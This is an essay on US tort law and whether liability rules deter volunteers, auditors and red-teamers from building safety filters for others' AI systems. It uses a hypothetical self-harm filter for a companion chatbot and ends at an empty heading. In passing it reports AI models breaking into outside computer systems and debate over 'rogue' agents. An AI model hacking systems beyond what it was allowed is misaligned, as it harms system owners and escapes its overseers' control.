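# When liability rules deter people from making AI systems safer for others

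## Who makes other people's AI systems safer, and what the law asks of them

People who did not build an AI system can often make it safer, and in most cases no law requires them to try. If they try and someone gets hurt, the injured person may be able to sue them. Such suits fall under tort law, the law of civil wrongs for which an injured person can claim compensation. State judges make most tort law in the United States, so there are about fifty closely related versions of it.

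A developer trains a model and releases it. A deployer uses a model in its own product or work. A helper is anyone other than the original developer who tries to make a system safer, and a mitigation is the change, tool, test or warning that the helper contributes.

### The helpers

Outside evaluators are the best known of the people who make others' AI systems safer. They test models for dangerous behavior, and some of them, called red-teamers, deliberately attack a model. For instance, a red-teamer might spend a week trying to get a chatbot to give advice on self-harm, then report which prompts worked. The heads of two evaluation groups, METR and Apollo Research, appeared at a Senate hearing in September 2026. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn recommended at the hearing that Congress require evaluators to work inside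 AI companies while a model is in development and while staff use it internally.

Paid auditors do narrower work. They compare a company's practices with a written set of requirements and sign a report on the result, which customers, insurers or officials may read. Demand for audits is likely to grow, because the safety commitment that AI executives signed at the White House that September refers to "layers of controls and audits", according to Roll Call.

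Other helpers change the system itself. Some publish free filters, small programs that read the conversation between a user and a chatbot and block or redirect the dangerous parts. With an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, a helper can go further and continue the training, say on thousands of examples of the model refusing to explain how to make a poison, and then publish the altered version. Deployers also add safeguards. A bank might forbid its AI agent to move money until an employee has approved the transfer. Unlike the volunteers, the bank already owes its customers a duty of care.

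Standards bodies work furthest from any particular model. Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026) describes voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents during AI training, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology and two federal security agencies published in October 2026. Courts may still look to such voluntary practices when they decide how careful a company should have been.

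### A filter for a companion chatbot

The legal position is easier to follow with a case in view. The one below is hypothetical and all its numbers are invented.

A developer releases an open-weight companion chatbot, a program that people talk to much like a friend. Various companies and hobbyists run it. A volunteer group then publishes a free filter that watches for signs that a user may be about to self-harm, and replies with a supportive message or ends the conversation. Those who install the filter are its adopters. Without it, their users would suffer 100 serious harms a year. The filter prevents 60 of these, leaving 40, but causes 5 new ones by wrongly reassuring people who needed help or cutting them off at a bad moment. Each harm is worth $1 million in damages.

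This kind of injury has already led to a lawsuit. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) describes the suit that Megan Garcia brought against Character.AI and Google after her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense bond with a chatbot, died by suicide in February 2024. Garcia alleged negligence, product liability and deceptive trade practices, and argued that the chatbot's humanlike design and lack of safeguards had contributed to her son's decline. In 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case. Garcia sued companies behind the product. The volunteer group is less directly connected to the product, but it still has to fall into some legal category.

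### What an injured person has to prove

The usual claim is negligence, which means harming someone by failing to take the reasonable care one owes them. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, divides the claim into duty, breach, causation and injury, each of which the plaintiff must prove by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely true than not. California's standard jury instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (2024), lists only three elements: the defendant was negligent, the plaintiff was harmed, and the negligence was a substantial factor in causing that harm. It omits duty because the judge, not the jury, decides whether a duty exists.

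Duty is seldom hard to show when the defendant has done something risky. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, describe a general duty to avoid carelessly injuring other people or damaging their property. A person or company owes this duty to everyone its activities foreseeably endanger, even without a contract or payment. Choi suggests that when a company offers an AI service free to the public, some courts might find no duty towards distant victims whom nobody could have foreseen at release. That is unlikely to help the volunteer group, because it wrote the filter specifically for people at risk of self-harm.

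Breach is the failure to take reasonable care, and good intentions are little defense because the standard is objective. Choi writes that the law would expect an unpaid hobbyist who builds AI models to know whatever a reasonably prudent model builder knows, just as it holds a newly licensed teenager to the same standard of driving as a professional. The hobbyist does not have to keep up with research that has yet to reach established practice. Courts also weigh how foreseeable and how grave the danger was against the burden of guarding against it. This standard is hard to apply to a self-harm filter because practice has hardly settled. Choi suggests that courts might do better to use their test for doctors and lawyers, which compares a defendant's conduct with the customs of the profession and accepts more than one school of thought. Under the usual test, a jury could decide that the whole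 field had been too lax, but the professional test would protect a group that followed a respectable minority method.

Causation has two parts. The plaintiff must show that the injury would not have happened without the defendant's conduct, and the injury must not be too remote or unforeseeable a consequence of that conduct. The first part is an obstacle in the filter example. The filter injured only 5 of the 45 people who still come to serious harm each year, so on statistics alone the chance that it injured any one of them is one in nine, far below the level of proof required. To succeed, a plaintiff would need evidence about her own case, such as a chat log showing that the filter ended the conversation minutes before she hurt herself. The second part matters more for people who retrain models. Choi observes that a developer has a stronger argument that an injury was unforeseeable when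 a third party has retrained the model and it now behaves quite differently. If that argument succeeds, the retrainer may be the obvious remaining defendant.

Finally, there must be an injury the law recognizes. Bodily harm and property damage qualify. Lost profits without physical injury usually do not, and emotional distress alone often does not either. Careless conduct that injures nobody gives no grounds for a claim, so people who made a bad filter would owe nothing if it hurt no one.

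### Causing harm and failing to prevent it

The general duty covers harm that a person causes (misfeasance) but ordinarily not harm that a person merely fails to prevent (nonfeasance). Mondaq's *California Tort Law* describes a "no duty to aid" rule, under which someone who did not create a danger is not liable for doing nothing about it unless a relationship between the parties gives rise to a duty to act. For example, a passerby who watches a stranger drown may not have committed a tort, even if the behavior is shameful.

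Even very sympathetic plaintiffs can lose under this rule. In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo*, several former taekwondo athletes sued their coach over sexual abuse and the United States Olympic Committee for failing to protect them from him. Justice Kruger (2021) began the California Supreme Court's opinion by stating that a negligence plaintiff must establish a legal duty of care. The court upheld the committee's dismissal from the case because, according to Justia's summary, the athletes had not adequately alleged a special relationship that would oblige the committee to protect them.

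This means that makers of AI filters face no liability for doing nothing. Many competent engineers could have written the self-harm filter and did not. The 100 people a year who are harmed without it have no claim against any of them, even an engineer who knew exactly what would happen.

Once the filter is in use, the 5 new harms look like misfeasance, since those people would not have been hurt if the group had stayed away. The 40 harms that the filter misses look like nonfeasance, because the danger came from elsewhere and the group failed to stop it. The group would not be liable for those 40 without the assumption-of-duty rule. Under that rule, a person who starts to protect someone else, with no prior obligation to do so, may have to use reasonable care.

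### When care is no defense

Liability for negligence depends on how the defendant behaved, but under strict liability the defendant pays for certain harms no matter how careful it was. AI Frontiers gives dynamite and the manufacture of consumer products as the standard examples. One reason for the rule is to spare victims from having to prove exactly what went wrong inside someone else's business. Someone injured by a product must still show that it was defective and that the defect caused the injury.

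If a court treated the filter as a defective product and applied a truly strict rule, the group would owe $5 million a year for the 5 new harms, assuming each victim could trace the injury to the filter. It would owe this even if it had tested the filter as thoroughly as anyone could ask. Under a negligence rule, the same careful group would owe nothing.

American law is less stark than this. Choi notes that courts have pulled product liability back towards reasonableness, so that much of it now resembles negligence but focuses on the product's design rather than the maker's conduct. It is also unclear whether software is a product. In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues found little case law on the question, and the most common answer was that software is not a product unless it forms part of a physical object. Garcia's suit, including its product liability claim, survived a motion to dismiss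 in 2025, which suggests that the older answer is weakening. Product cases can also reach well beyond the manufacturer. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1220. Negligence* (2025), an instruction for negligence claims about products, applies to defendants who designed, supplied, installed, inspected or repaired the product, and several kinds of AI helper do work that fits one of those descriptions.

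Europe has gone further by treating standalone software as a product under strict liability from December 9, 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). The rules exempt free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which would probably protect the volunteer group but not a company that built the filter into a paid service.

### The puzzle

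| | No filter | Filter in use |
|---|---|---|
| Serious harms a year | 100 | 45 |
| Value of those harms | $100 million | $45 million |
| Harms over which someone might sue the group | 0 | 5 to 45 |

The group's filter prevents a net 55 harms a year, and the group receives nothing for it. Most of the 60 people the filter saves will never know that it saved them, and they would owe the group nothing if they did. The 5 people it injures can sue, and the 40 it fails to protect may be able to, depending on whether the group took on a duty towards them. A company could cover its expected legal costs by charging more for the filter, but the volunteers give it away, and their only certain way to avoid the risk is not to publish it.

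The 5 people injured still have a grievance, because they were safe until the filter arrived. If they cannot sue, they go uncompensated for injuries caused by a filter that protects everybody else. The prospect of a suit also gives the group a reason to find out why its filter wrongly reassures people, and perhaps to reduce the number injured from 5 to 2. A group that took reasonable care ought to win a negligence case, although it would still have to pay a lawyer. We would need empirical evidence, not just this arithmetic, to know how much the prospect of a suit deters helpers.

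### The turn to liability in autumn 2026

The problem has become more pressing because senior American officials have chosen liability as a main way to make AI safe. They did so after AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into outside computer systems, including some that belonged to governments. In September 2026 David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, argued that product liability and the market, rather than an approval process, should discipline AI companies. That same week Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that the best guarantee of safety was for creators to be "liable for what they build and generate", according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* (2026).

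On October 9 the administration's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, warned developers to report incidents and repair the harm or face unspecified consequences. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, found few precedents on who pays for the damage a rogue agent does or on how careful companies have to be. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports the law professor Gabriel Weil's view that an agent could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, and that under current law possibly no one would be liable. Paul Ohm of Georgetown University, speaking at the September Senate hearing, thought the common law was flexible enough to handle such cases, but still urged Congress to make developers strictly liable.

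Legislators have not agreed on a liability standard. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities, while a draft from Representative Lori Trahan would hold developers responsible even if they took reasonable care. In November, Trump's AI task force discussed how infrastructure operators might report attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). The Justice Department's guidance of December 3 creates no new legal obligations, according to Smalley (2026) in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*. Smalley reports that prosecutors may give a company credit for a sensible risk program that failed to prevent misconduct, but private plaintiffs don't have to.

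Nearly all of this argument has been about developers and the businesses that use their models. Bessent's case for liability is most persuasive there, because a developer facing large damages can build more carefully or slow down. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) quotes an interview in which Bessent said that developers can slow down whenever they like. The volunteer group, however, can respond to the same pressure by withdrawing its filter, which raises the number of serious harms from 45 back to 100.

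## How negligence law judges a mitigation that helps many people and harms a few

If the volunteer group built its filter carefully, it has a good defense to a negligence claim. Courts weigh the danger against the burden of avoiding it, and they can count the protection other people would lose as part of that burden. The group's risk comes mostly from mistaken verdicts, lawyers' bills and uncertainty about how much care is enough.

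### Weighing the burden against the risk

The best-known version of this test comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.*, a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor with no attendant aboard. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a defendant is careless if the burden of a precaution (B) is less than the probability of harm without it (P) times the size of the loss (L):

B < P × L

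Few precautions remove a danger completely, so in practice the right-hand side is how much the precaution would have reduced the expected harm.

To use the Hand formula, a plaintiff has to name a precaution the group failed to take. She might argue that it should never have published the filter. Withholding it would have spared 5 people a year, a saving of $5 million, but left 60 others unprotected, at a cost of $60 million, so publishing it was reasonable.

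Courts weigh risks to other people in this way. In *Cooley v. Public Service Co.* (1940), cited in Porat's *Misalignments in Tort Law* (2011), a New Hampshire telephone subscriber suffered nervous shock from a sudden loud noise on the line. The court held that the telephone company had not been negligent, because reducing the risk to subscribers would have increased the risk of electrocuting bystanders.

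A good plaintiff's lawyer would argue that the group should have taken a more modest precaution. Suppose another round of testing, at $300,000 a year, would have shown why the filter wrongly reassures people and cut the new harms from 5 to 2 without weakening its protection. The testing would have prevented $3 million in harm, so the group was negligent to skip it, even though its filter prevented far more harm than it caused. Now suppose the group did this testing, and a further round at the same price would prevent only one more harm every five years. Preventing that harm is worth $200,000 a year, which is less than the testing costs, so the group may skip the further round. A carefully built filter therefore meets the negligence standard, because any remaining improvement would cost more than the harm it would prevent.

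This standard is demanding for volunteers, who may not have $300,000. Lack of money is usually no excuse, because the standard of care is objective. The group could lose in court even though its untested filter would leave chatbot users much safer than no filter.

Real trials are also less exact than the formula. According to Porat, some scholars have found that American courts rarely cite or apply it, and most states' model jury instructions omit it. He thinks courts still compare burden and risk to some extent. A jury asked what a reasonably careful person would have done may well reach the result the formula gives, but the group cannot be sure of that when it decides whether to publish.

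### Tracing an injury to the carelessness

A plaintiff who has shown that the filter hurt her must also show that she would have escaped injury if the group had been careful. If the missing test would have cut the new harms from 5 to 2, it would have spared 3 of the 5 people injured. Without better evidence about individuals, each has a 60% chance of being among those 3, which is more likely than not. All 5 could therefore recover, and the group would pay $5 million for carelessness that caused $3 million of harm. If the test would only have cut the harms from 5 to 3, each plaintiff's chance would be 40%, and the group would pay nothing for carelessness that caused $2 million of harm.

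Porat would let courts award damages in proportion to the probability of causation in some cases where causation is inherently hard to prove. The group would then pay $3 million in the first version of the example and $2 million in the second. He acknowledges that this is hard to reconcile with corrective justice, the view that tort law exists to make a wrongdoer repair the wrong done to a particular victim. If there is only a 40% chance that the defendant caused the plaintiff's harm, the defendant probably did this plaintiff no wrong. Courts rarely award damages this way, although they have done so in some cases over DES, a drug sold by many manufacturers, where victims could not identify whose product had injured them.

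The injury must also result from the kind of risk that made the conduct careless. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American tort law, gives the example of a hunter who hands a loaded gun to a child. If the child drops it and breaks her toe, the hunter is not liable, because handing her the gun was careless due to the risk that she might shoot someone. Porat disagrees, arguing that every foreseeable risk contributes to the carelessness. Under the *Restatement*'s approach, a group that was careless only about the wording of its supportive messages might not have to pay for an injury with a different kind of cause, such as a software conflict that shut down an adopter's emergency line.

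### The 60 people who never come to court

Whether the filter looks helpful or harmful depends on the baseline. It prevents a net 55 serious harms a year compared with no filter, but a perfect filter would also spare the 5 people this one injures and the 40 others it fails to protect. The Hand formula uses a third baseline, the best version that the group could reasonably have built.

A plaintiff will still ask the jury to compare the filter with one that would not have failed her. She can describe her injury in person, while the 60 people saved are known only through a statistical estimate. The group would need an expert to compare self-harm among users of chatbots with and without the filter, and it could not name anyone whose life the filter had saved. Porat suggests, in discussing a different problem, that judges and jurors may focus on unusual circumstances when they explain why an accident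 happened. A filter that tells a suicidal user she sounds fine is one such circumstance. Solomon, writing about the jury's role in negligence cases, uses psychological research to question whether juries that apply general standards are well placed to identify social norms.

If the jury finds the group negligent, saving 60 people does not reduce the damages it owes. Porat and Posner (2014), in *Offsetting Benefits*, illustrate this with a driver who rushes a heart attack patient to the hospital and hits a pedestrian on the way. No rule lets the driver deduct the value of the patient's life from what he owes the pedestrian. Courts consider the effects on third parties when they decide whether the driver was negligent, but ignore them once they have decided that he was. Porat's earlier article cites a real case, *Hebert v. Perkins* (1972), in which a driver ran a red light while taking his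 passenger to the hospital. A Louisiana court held him liable for the injuries to both the other driver and the passenger.

### Crediting the risks that a defendant reduced

Porat (2007), in *Offsetting Risks*, argues that courts should also take the reduced risks into account when they set damages. In his main example, a doctor chooses between two equally useful treatments. Treatment A carries a 10% chance of a loss of 5,000 to the patient's left arm, an expected loss of 500. Treatment B carries a 10% chance of a loss of 4,000 to the right arm, an expected loss of 400. The doctor negligently chooses A, and the patient loses 5,000. Under current law the doctor owes all 5,000, although the bad choice increased the expected loss by only 100. Porat would reduce the award to 1,000. A doctor who made this mistake many times would then pay, on average, for the extra harm the mistakes caused.

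The same reasoning applies to a filter whose sensitivity the group can adjust. Suppose its current, sensitive setting prevents 60 harms and causes 5, while a moderate setting would prevent 58 and cause 2. The moderate setting would prevent a net 56 harms rather than 55, so a court might find the group negligent for not using it. Three of the people injured would have escaped injury under the moderate setting, so current law would make the group pay $3 million. But the moderate setting would have left 2 other people unprotected, so the group's mistake cost society only $1 million. Porat's principle would reduce each award by two thirds.

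Under a more ambitious version, courts would credit the group with all 60 people it saved, which would eliminate its liability. Porat and Posner accept that the net cost to society is the right starting point, but they give several reasons for courts to be reluctant. Benefits can be hard to measure. Some would have occurred anyway, so a driver deserves little credit for a trip that an ambulance would have made more safely. By the same logic, the group would deserve little credit if the chatbot's developer had been about to release an equally good filter.

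Another of their objections is harder for a helper to answer. They imagine a wealthy resident, Jones, who builds a park that pleases some neighbors and annoys others equally with its noise. If Jones can set the pleasure against the annoyance, she owes nothing and has no financial reason to spend a little more on a quieter design. Similarly, a group that could set 60 saved lives against 5 injuries would owe nothing whether it injured 5 people or 2. Its members might still care enough to fix the filter, but the law would give them no financial reason to. The narrower principle avoids most of this problem because a helper gets credit only for reducing risks that the better choice would have increased.

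Corrective justice theorists object even to the narrow version. Porat's injured patient has lost 5,000, and there was a 90% chance that treatment B would have done no harm. Deducting the expected loss from treatment B would reduce the award only to 4,600, far above 1,000. Porat answers that private or social insurance should make up the difference. Shmueli's *Offsetting Risks in Tort Law* (2009) criticizes the principle mainly because courts would find it hard to apply.

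The objection has more force when the benefits go to somebody else. A pedestrian, for example, gains nothing from the heart attack patient's survival. Porat therefore suggests a compromise in which courts would credit a reduced risk only when the person who faced it also faced the increased risk. Chatbot users arguably meet this condition. The filter cuts an at-risk user's overall chance of serious harm by more than half, and she does not know beforehand whether she will be one of the 60 it saves or one of the 5 it hurts, although this is known once she is injured.

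### Custom and new safety methods

The group's position may be worse if its filter works in a new way. In *Torts and Innovation* (2008), Parchomovsky and Stein argue that courts' reliance on customary practice taxes innovators and subsidizes people who copy conventional methods. They imagine a physician, Jane, who invents a better way to stabilize the heads of accident victims. Out of every 1,000 patients, her method permanently injures 20, while the customary one injures 50. Doctors who use the customary method may nevertheless win every suit because they followed custom, while those who adopt Jane's method may have to pay for all 20 injuries.

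Several rules contribute to this result. Courts tend to presume that a defendant who departed from a safety custom was negligent, unless the defendant proves otherwise. Under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a jury may infer negligence from an unusual accident involving something under the defendant's exclusive control, and a defendant who took the conventional precautions can more easily resist that inference. Many state courts also exclude expert testimony that falls outside the scientific consensus. This could badly hurt the volunteer group, whose case depends on an expert who can show that a new kind of filter saves lives.

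Parchomovsky and Stein expect some inventors to stop before bringing a product to market, because they face little liability until people use it, and others to make only small improvements to familiar methods. Liability should deter inventors less when a new method is much better, since the gains can outweigh the added liability. But this assumes that the innovator profits from the improvement, which volunteers do not.

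How much custom matters outside medicine is less clear. Hemel (2016), in *Tort Law as a Public Good*, recalls Hand's statement in *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case about tugboats without working radios, that custom is "never" the measure of negligence. Juries can therefore find a whole industry too lax, which ought to help innovators but may not help them much in AI. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, expects courts to ask the narrow question of whether a company used well-established alignment techniques and safety practices. Choi's professional standard also wouldn't do much for the first group to try a method, because that group has no minority school of thought to point to.

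Parchomovsky and Stein propose two remedies. Courts could stop giving custom special weight and compare costs and benefits directly, or they could give worthwhile innovations the same status as custom. The first remedy would give up some of the benefits of custom, which makes verdicts more predictable and limits the influence of jurors' biases. Solomon would have courts rely on custom more, along with statutes, regulations and market evidence. Predictable verdicts could matter a lot to a helper using a familiar method.

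### What careful help costs

If courts never erred and lawsuits cost nothing, negligence law would deter only careless groups from helping. A careful group would take every precaution worth its cost, so it would win every case and pay nothing.

In practice, courts make mistakes and legal defense costs money. Suppose the group has taken reasonable care, but all 5 people injured by its filter each year sue. Each defense costs $200,000, and the group has a 10% chance of wrongly losing each case. The expected cost per suit is then $300,000, made up of $100,000 in damages and $200,000 in legal fees. The five suits cost an expected $1.5 million a year, with no revenue to cover it.

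More generally, with *n* suits, a chance *p* of losing each one, damages *D* and defense costs *C*, the expected cost of liability is *n*(*pD* + *C*). A helper who considers only the money and the good it does will go ahead if

*R* + *A* > *K* + *n*(*pD* + *C*)

where *R* is the revenue, *A* is what doing good is worth to the helper in money terms, and *K* is the cost of building the mitigation. Most of the benefit to other people does not appear in the inequality. It counts only to the extent that they pay for it or the helper cares about them.

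The result is quite sensitive to the assumptions:

| Assumption | Suits a year | Chance of losing each | Defense cost per suit | Expected annual cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 5 | 10% | $200,000 | $1.5 million |
| Courts never err | 5 | 0% | $200,000 | $1.0 million |
| Defense is free | 5 | 10% | $0 | $0.5 million |
| Judges dismiss every suit early | 5 | 0% | $20,000 | $0.1 million |
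| Only one injured person sues | 1 | 10% | $200,000 | $0.3 million |
| The standard of care is very unclear | 5 | 40% | $200,000 | $3.0 million |
| More testing cuts the new harms to 2 | 2 | 10% | $200,000 | $0.6 million |
| Twice as many people use the filter | 10 | 10% | $200,000 | $3.0 million |

Two thirds of the cost in the starting case comes from defending suits, most of which the group wins. Even if crediting reduced risks eliminated damages altogether, the group would still face $1 million in legal fees, and probably more, because it would have to prove how many people the filter had saved. Early dismissal would do much more for careful helpers.

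The 40% row may be realistic for a new kind of safety tool. Choi points out that the National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to "human judgment" and acknowledges a lack of consensus on how to measure risks reliably. If experts cannot agree on how to measure a filter's safety, a volunteer group will struggle to predict whether a jury will think it did enough.

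Liability does give the group a useful incentive to reduce the new harms. If $300,000 of testing can cut them from 5 to 2, the group saves $900,000 a year in expected costs. But it saves the full $1.5 million by withdrawing the filter. The group can also expect to pay more as it helps more people, as the last row of the table shows.

Averages also understate the risk to a small organization. If the 5 cases were independent, the group would have about a 41% chance of losing at least one, and a single $1 million judgment could bankrupt it. But the cases are closely related because all 5 plaintiffs would criticize the same design, so one adverse ruling might lead to losses in all 5. If the group turned out to have a duty to prevent the 40 harms the filter misses, any suits over those harms would add to the cost.

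Helpers may also stay in the field but choose less useful mitigations. Porat describes a similar problem in medicine, where a doctor may choose a cesarean section even when a vaginal delivery would be better for the patient, because harms from a cesarean are harder to prove in court. The volunteer group could replace its filter with a banner that shows a crisis line number. Suppose the banner prevents 20 harms and causes none that anyone could trace to it. The group's expected liability falls to almost nothing, but 35 more people a year suffer serious harm than with the original filter.

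### Why unpaid helpers are easy to deter

Weil thinks that people exaggerate how much liability would discourage AI innovation. If AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, companies will still have strong reasons to invest in it after paying for the harm it does. This is a fair point about developers, who can charge their customers. The volunteer group has no way to collect anything, even though $25,000 for each of the 60 harms it prevents would cover its expected liability, and each harm costs $1 million.

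William Landes and Richard Posner applied economics to this kind of problem in *Salvors, Finders, Good Samaritans, and Other Rescuers* (1978). In a related paper, *Altruism in Law and Economics*, they describe altruism as fragile. Concern for others may be enough to motivate an easy rescue, such as throwing a rope to a swimmer, and American law usually offers no reward for it. When a rescue is expensive, altruism is less reliable, and the law sometimes provides a reward. Their examples are physicians who rescue people on land and rescuers at sea, who might otherwise be deterred by the expense.

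Writing the filter might take a few weekends, which a generous person could easily volunteer, but it also adds $1.5 million a year in expected liability. The law offers no reward to offset that. Porat and Posner explain that people who help others without being asked usually cannot claim payment, partly because the market or the government might have provided the same benefit more efficiently. That reason is weak if nobody else was going to write the filter.

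Altruism is somewhat stronger than this suggests. The filter's net benefit is $55 million a year, so a group that valued each dollar of benefit to strangers at even three cents would accept $1.5 million in expected costs, if it had the money. Many volunteers probably do care that much. They are more likely to stop because they cannot pay, or because they fear losing their savings over free software. Each engineer who could write the filter can also hope that someone else will take the risk.

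### Where the deterrent is weaker

The arithmetic assumes that injured people sue and that the group pays. Often one or the other will not happen.

Free software usually comes with a license that disclaims liability. The license gives the group some protection against claims by adopters, who accept it when they install the filter. It gives much less protection against claims by a chatbot's users, who are the most likely to be physically injured and have probably never seen the license, let alone agreed to it. An adopter could put a similar waiver in its own terms of service, but courts do not always enforce waivers of liability for bodily injury. Porat cites *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California*, in which the California Supreme Court in 1963 refused to enforce a waiver that a hospital had obtained from a patient. A chatbot is less essential than a hospital, so a court might be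 more willing to enforce an adopter's waiver, though perhaps not when the user is a child in crisis.

A specific warning can be more useful than a general disclaimer. If the group tells adopters that the filter sometimes reassures people who need help, and that a human should review certain conversations, a court can count that precaution in the group's favor. The warning may also prevent some of the injuries.

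Contracts can move the cost to someone better able to bear it. A company that adopts the filter might promise to defend the group and pay any judgment, which would make sense if the filter prevents many more suits against the company than it causes. Choi notes that employers share liability for negligent acts their employees commit at work, and so have good reason to insure and defend them. An engineer who writes the same filter as an employee of a chatbot company therefore has much less to worry about personally than a volunteer, though this may not be true of an independent contractor.

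Insurance protects a helper from ruin, but someone has to pay the premiums. An insurer that expected to pay out $1.5 million a year and added 30% for expenses and profit would charge $1.95 million. It might charge more for a new kind of filter with no record of claims, or refuse to cover it. The Brookings Institution has noted that small innovators in emerging technologies may be unable to pay for unexpected, uninsured harms.

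Some groups are unlikely to be sued because they have so little money. A plaintiff's lawyer who is paid a share of the winnings has little reason to pursue a club with $3,000 in the bank when the chatbot company can also be sued. But incorporating generally protects a group's members only from the organization's debts, not from liability for their own negligence, and the person who wrote the faulty code might have a house or other assets worth pursuing.

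Many AI mitigations carry only financial risks. If a free filter wrongly blocks a bank's AI agent from making a profitable trade, the bank usually cannot recover its lost profits in negligence. Porat and Posner report that a common explanation for this rule is that one person's financial loss is often another's gain. When a collision between two ships blocks a river, for example, shipping companies lose business and trucking companies may win it. The rule has exceptions. According to Choi, some courts allow recovery for data breaches, so people who write security tools have less protection than people who write trading filters. The rule also does not apply to professional malpractice. If courts treated AI builders as professionals, as Choi suggests, people who offer free mitigations might have to pay for purely financial losses that ordinary negligence law would not make them cover.

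## When starting to help creates a duty to help well

The 40 people a year the filter fails to protect would normally have no claim against the volunteer group. The main exception is the assumption-of-duty rule, which can make someone liable for carelessly giving help they weren't required to give.

Most American courts take the rule from the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* of 1965, an earlier edition of the summary that gives the example of the hunter and the child. Courts don't have to follow it, but many quote it almost as if it were a statute.

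### What the rule requires

Section 323 covers help given directly to the person in danger, and Section 324A covers help to one party that protects another. For example, an electrician who repairs a shop's ceiling light works for the shopkeeper but also protects the customers underneath. The Illinois Supreme Court's *Bell v. Hutsell* (2011) reprints both sections. They apply only if the helper undertook, for free or for pay, to provide a service that it should recognize as "necessary for the protection of" a person or that person's property. Carelessness in providing the service must also have led to physical harm.

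A plaintiff who gets past this threshold must also show at least one of the following:

- The helper's carelessness increased the risk of the harm.
- The harm happened because somebody relied on the help. Under section 324A, this can be either the party that received the help or the person it protects.
- The helper had taken over a duty that the party it was helping already owed to the injured person. Only section 324A includes this possibility.

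Section 324A fits best because the group supplies its filter to adopters and the filter protects their users. Section 323 would matter if the group ran its own service and users talked to it directly. Both sections apply only if the provider should have recognized that its service was necessary to protect someone. A plaintiff could meet that requirement in either case, because the filter's whole purpose is to prevent self-harm. The requirement could protect someone from liability if they publish a general tool for sorting messages by mood and a chatbot company later uses it to spot suicidal users.

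The *Restatement (Third)* covers the same two situations in sections 42 and 43. Its threshold for a duty is a little lower, because the helper need only have reason to know that the service will reduce a risk of physical harm. But it is stricter about what counts as increasing the risk. A law review article, *Duty Under Negligent Breach of Contract Claims* (2014), gives the example of someone who promises to fix a broken traffic light and never does. The light is no more dangerous than it was before the promise, so the broken promise did not increase the risk. An injured driver would have to show that somebody relied on the promise, or that the defendant had taken over another party's duty to keep drivers safe.

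States differ on which edition they follow. Pennsylvania still uses the Second, according to *Byers v. Finishing Systems, Inc* (2026), decided by the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for that region.

### Protection that people had come to count on

The classic cases involve people who stopped protecting themselves because someone else seemed to be protecting them. In the 1920s the Erie Railroad kept a watchman at a busy crossing in Cleveland, although no statute or ordinance required one. Stewart, a passenger in a truck, knew about the watchman and took his absence from the road as a sign that it was safe to cross. The watchman was in or beside his shanty and gave no warning until it was too late. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the verdict for Stewart in *Erie R. Co. v. Stewart* (1930). The railroad had taught travelers to rely on the watchman, so it was responsible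 if he did his job carelessly or if it withdrew him without notice.

The majority thought that a traveler who had never heard of the watchman would have a weaker claim, which would depend on whether the crossing was dangerous enough to need a watchman. Judge Tuttle agreed with the result but not with this distinction. He argued that a railroad should expect any traveler to know of a well-established custom and rely on it, perhaps having learned of it only a moment earlier. Most chatbot users don't know that a filter reads their messages, so Tuttle's view would help them more than the majority's. Still, the volunteer group did not build the chatbot, whereas the railroad ran the trains that made the crossing dangerous and would have owed travelers some care even without a watchman.

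The Coast Guard was in a position more like the group's. In 1951 its light on Chandeleur Island in the Gulf of Mexico went out, and a tug ran aground with a barge, ruining about $63,000 of cargo. In *Indian Towing Co. v. United States* (1955), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Coast Guard had no obligation to run a lighthouse there. But once it had led sailors to rely on the light, it had to take reasonable care to keep the light working, detect any failure, and then repair it or warn people. By the same reasoning, a group whose filter others rely on may have to keep checking that it works.

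A New York case, *Florence v. Goldberg* (1978), shows how help can leave someone worse off. In Brooklyn in 1967, the police stationed a guard at a busy crossing near a school. Darryle Davis, a first-grader, walked to and from school with his mother for two weeks, and she saw the guard there every day. She then took a job and let him go without an escort. If the city had never provided a guard, she would have arranged for someone to walk with him. One morning that November, the guard called in sick. The police neither sent a replacement nor told the school, and a taxi hit Darryle on his way home, causing severe brain damage. The New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, upheld a verdict that made the city 75% responsible.

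Later plaintiffs have lost when they couldn't show this kind of reliance. A New York court found for the city in *Rosado v Alhati* partly because the father had left his daughter at school knowing the guard was not at his post. New York Appellate Digest (2018) reports another crossing-guard case that failed because the city's staff had no direct contact with the plaintiffs, even though the guard used to greet the children. New York requires such contact in suits against a city over protection it volunteered, but that requirement might not protect a private group.

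A chatbot company could easily make the same decision as the mother. Suppose it employs people to read worrying conversations, and they prevent 20 serious harms a year, while another 100 still occur. The company installs the free filter and lets these reviewers go. If an update to the chatbot then silently stops the filter from working, there will be 120 serious harms a year, 20 more than if the group had never written the filter.

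### Help that keeps better help away

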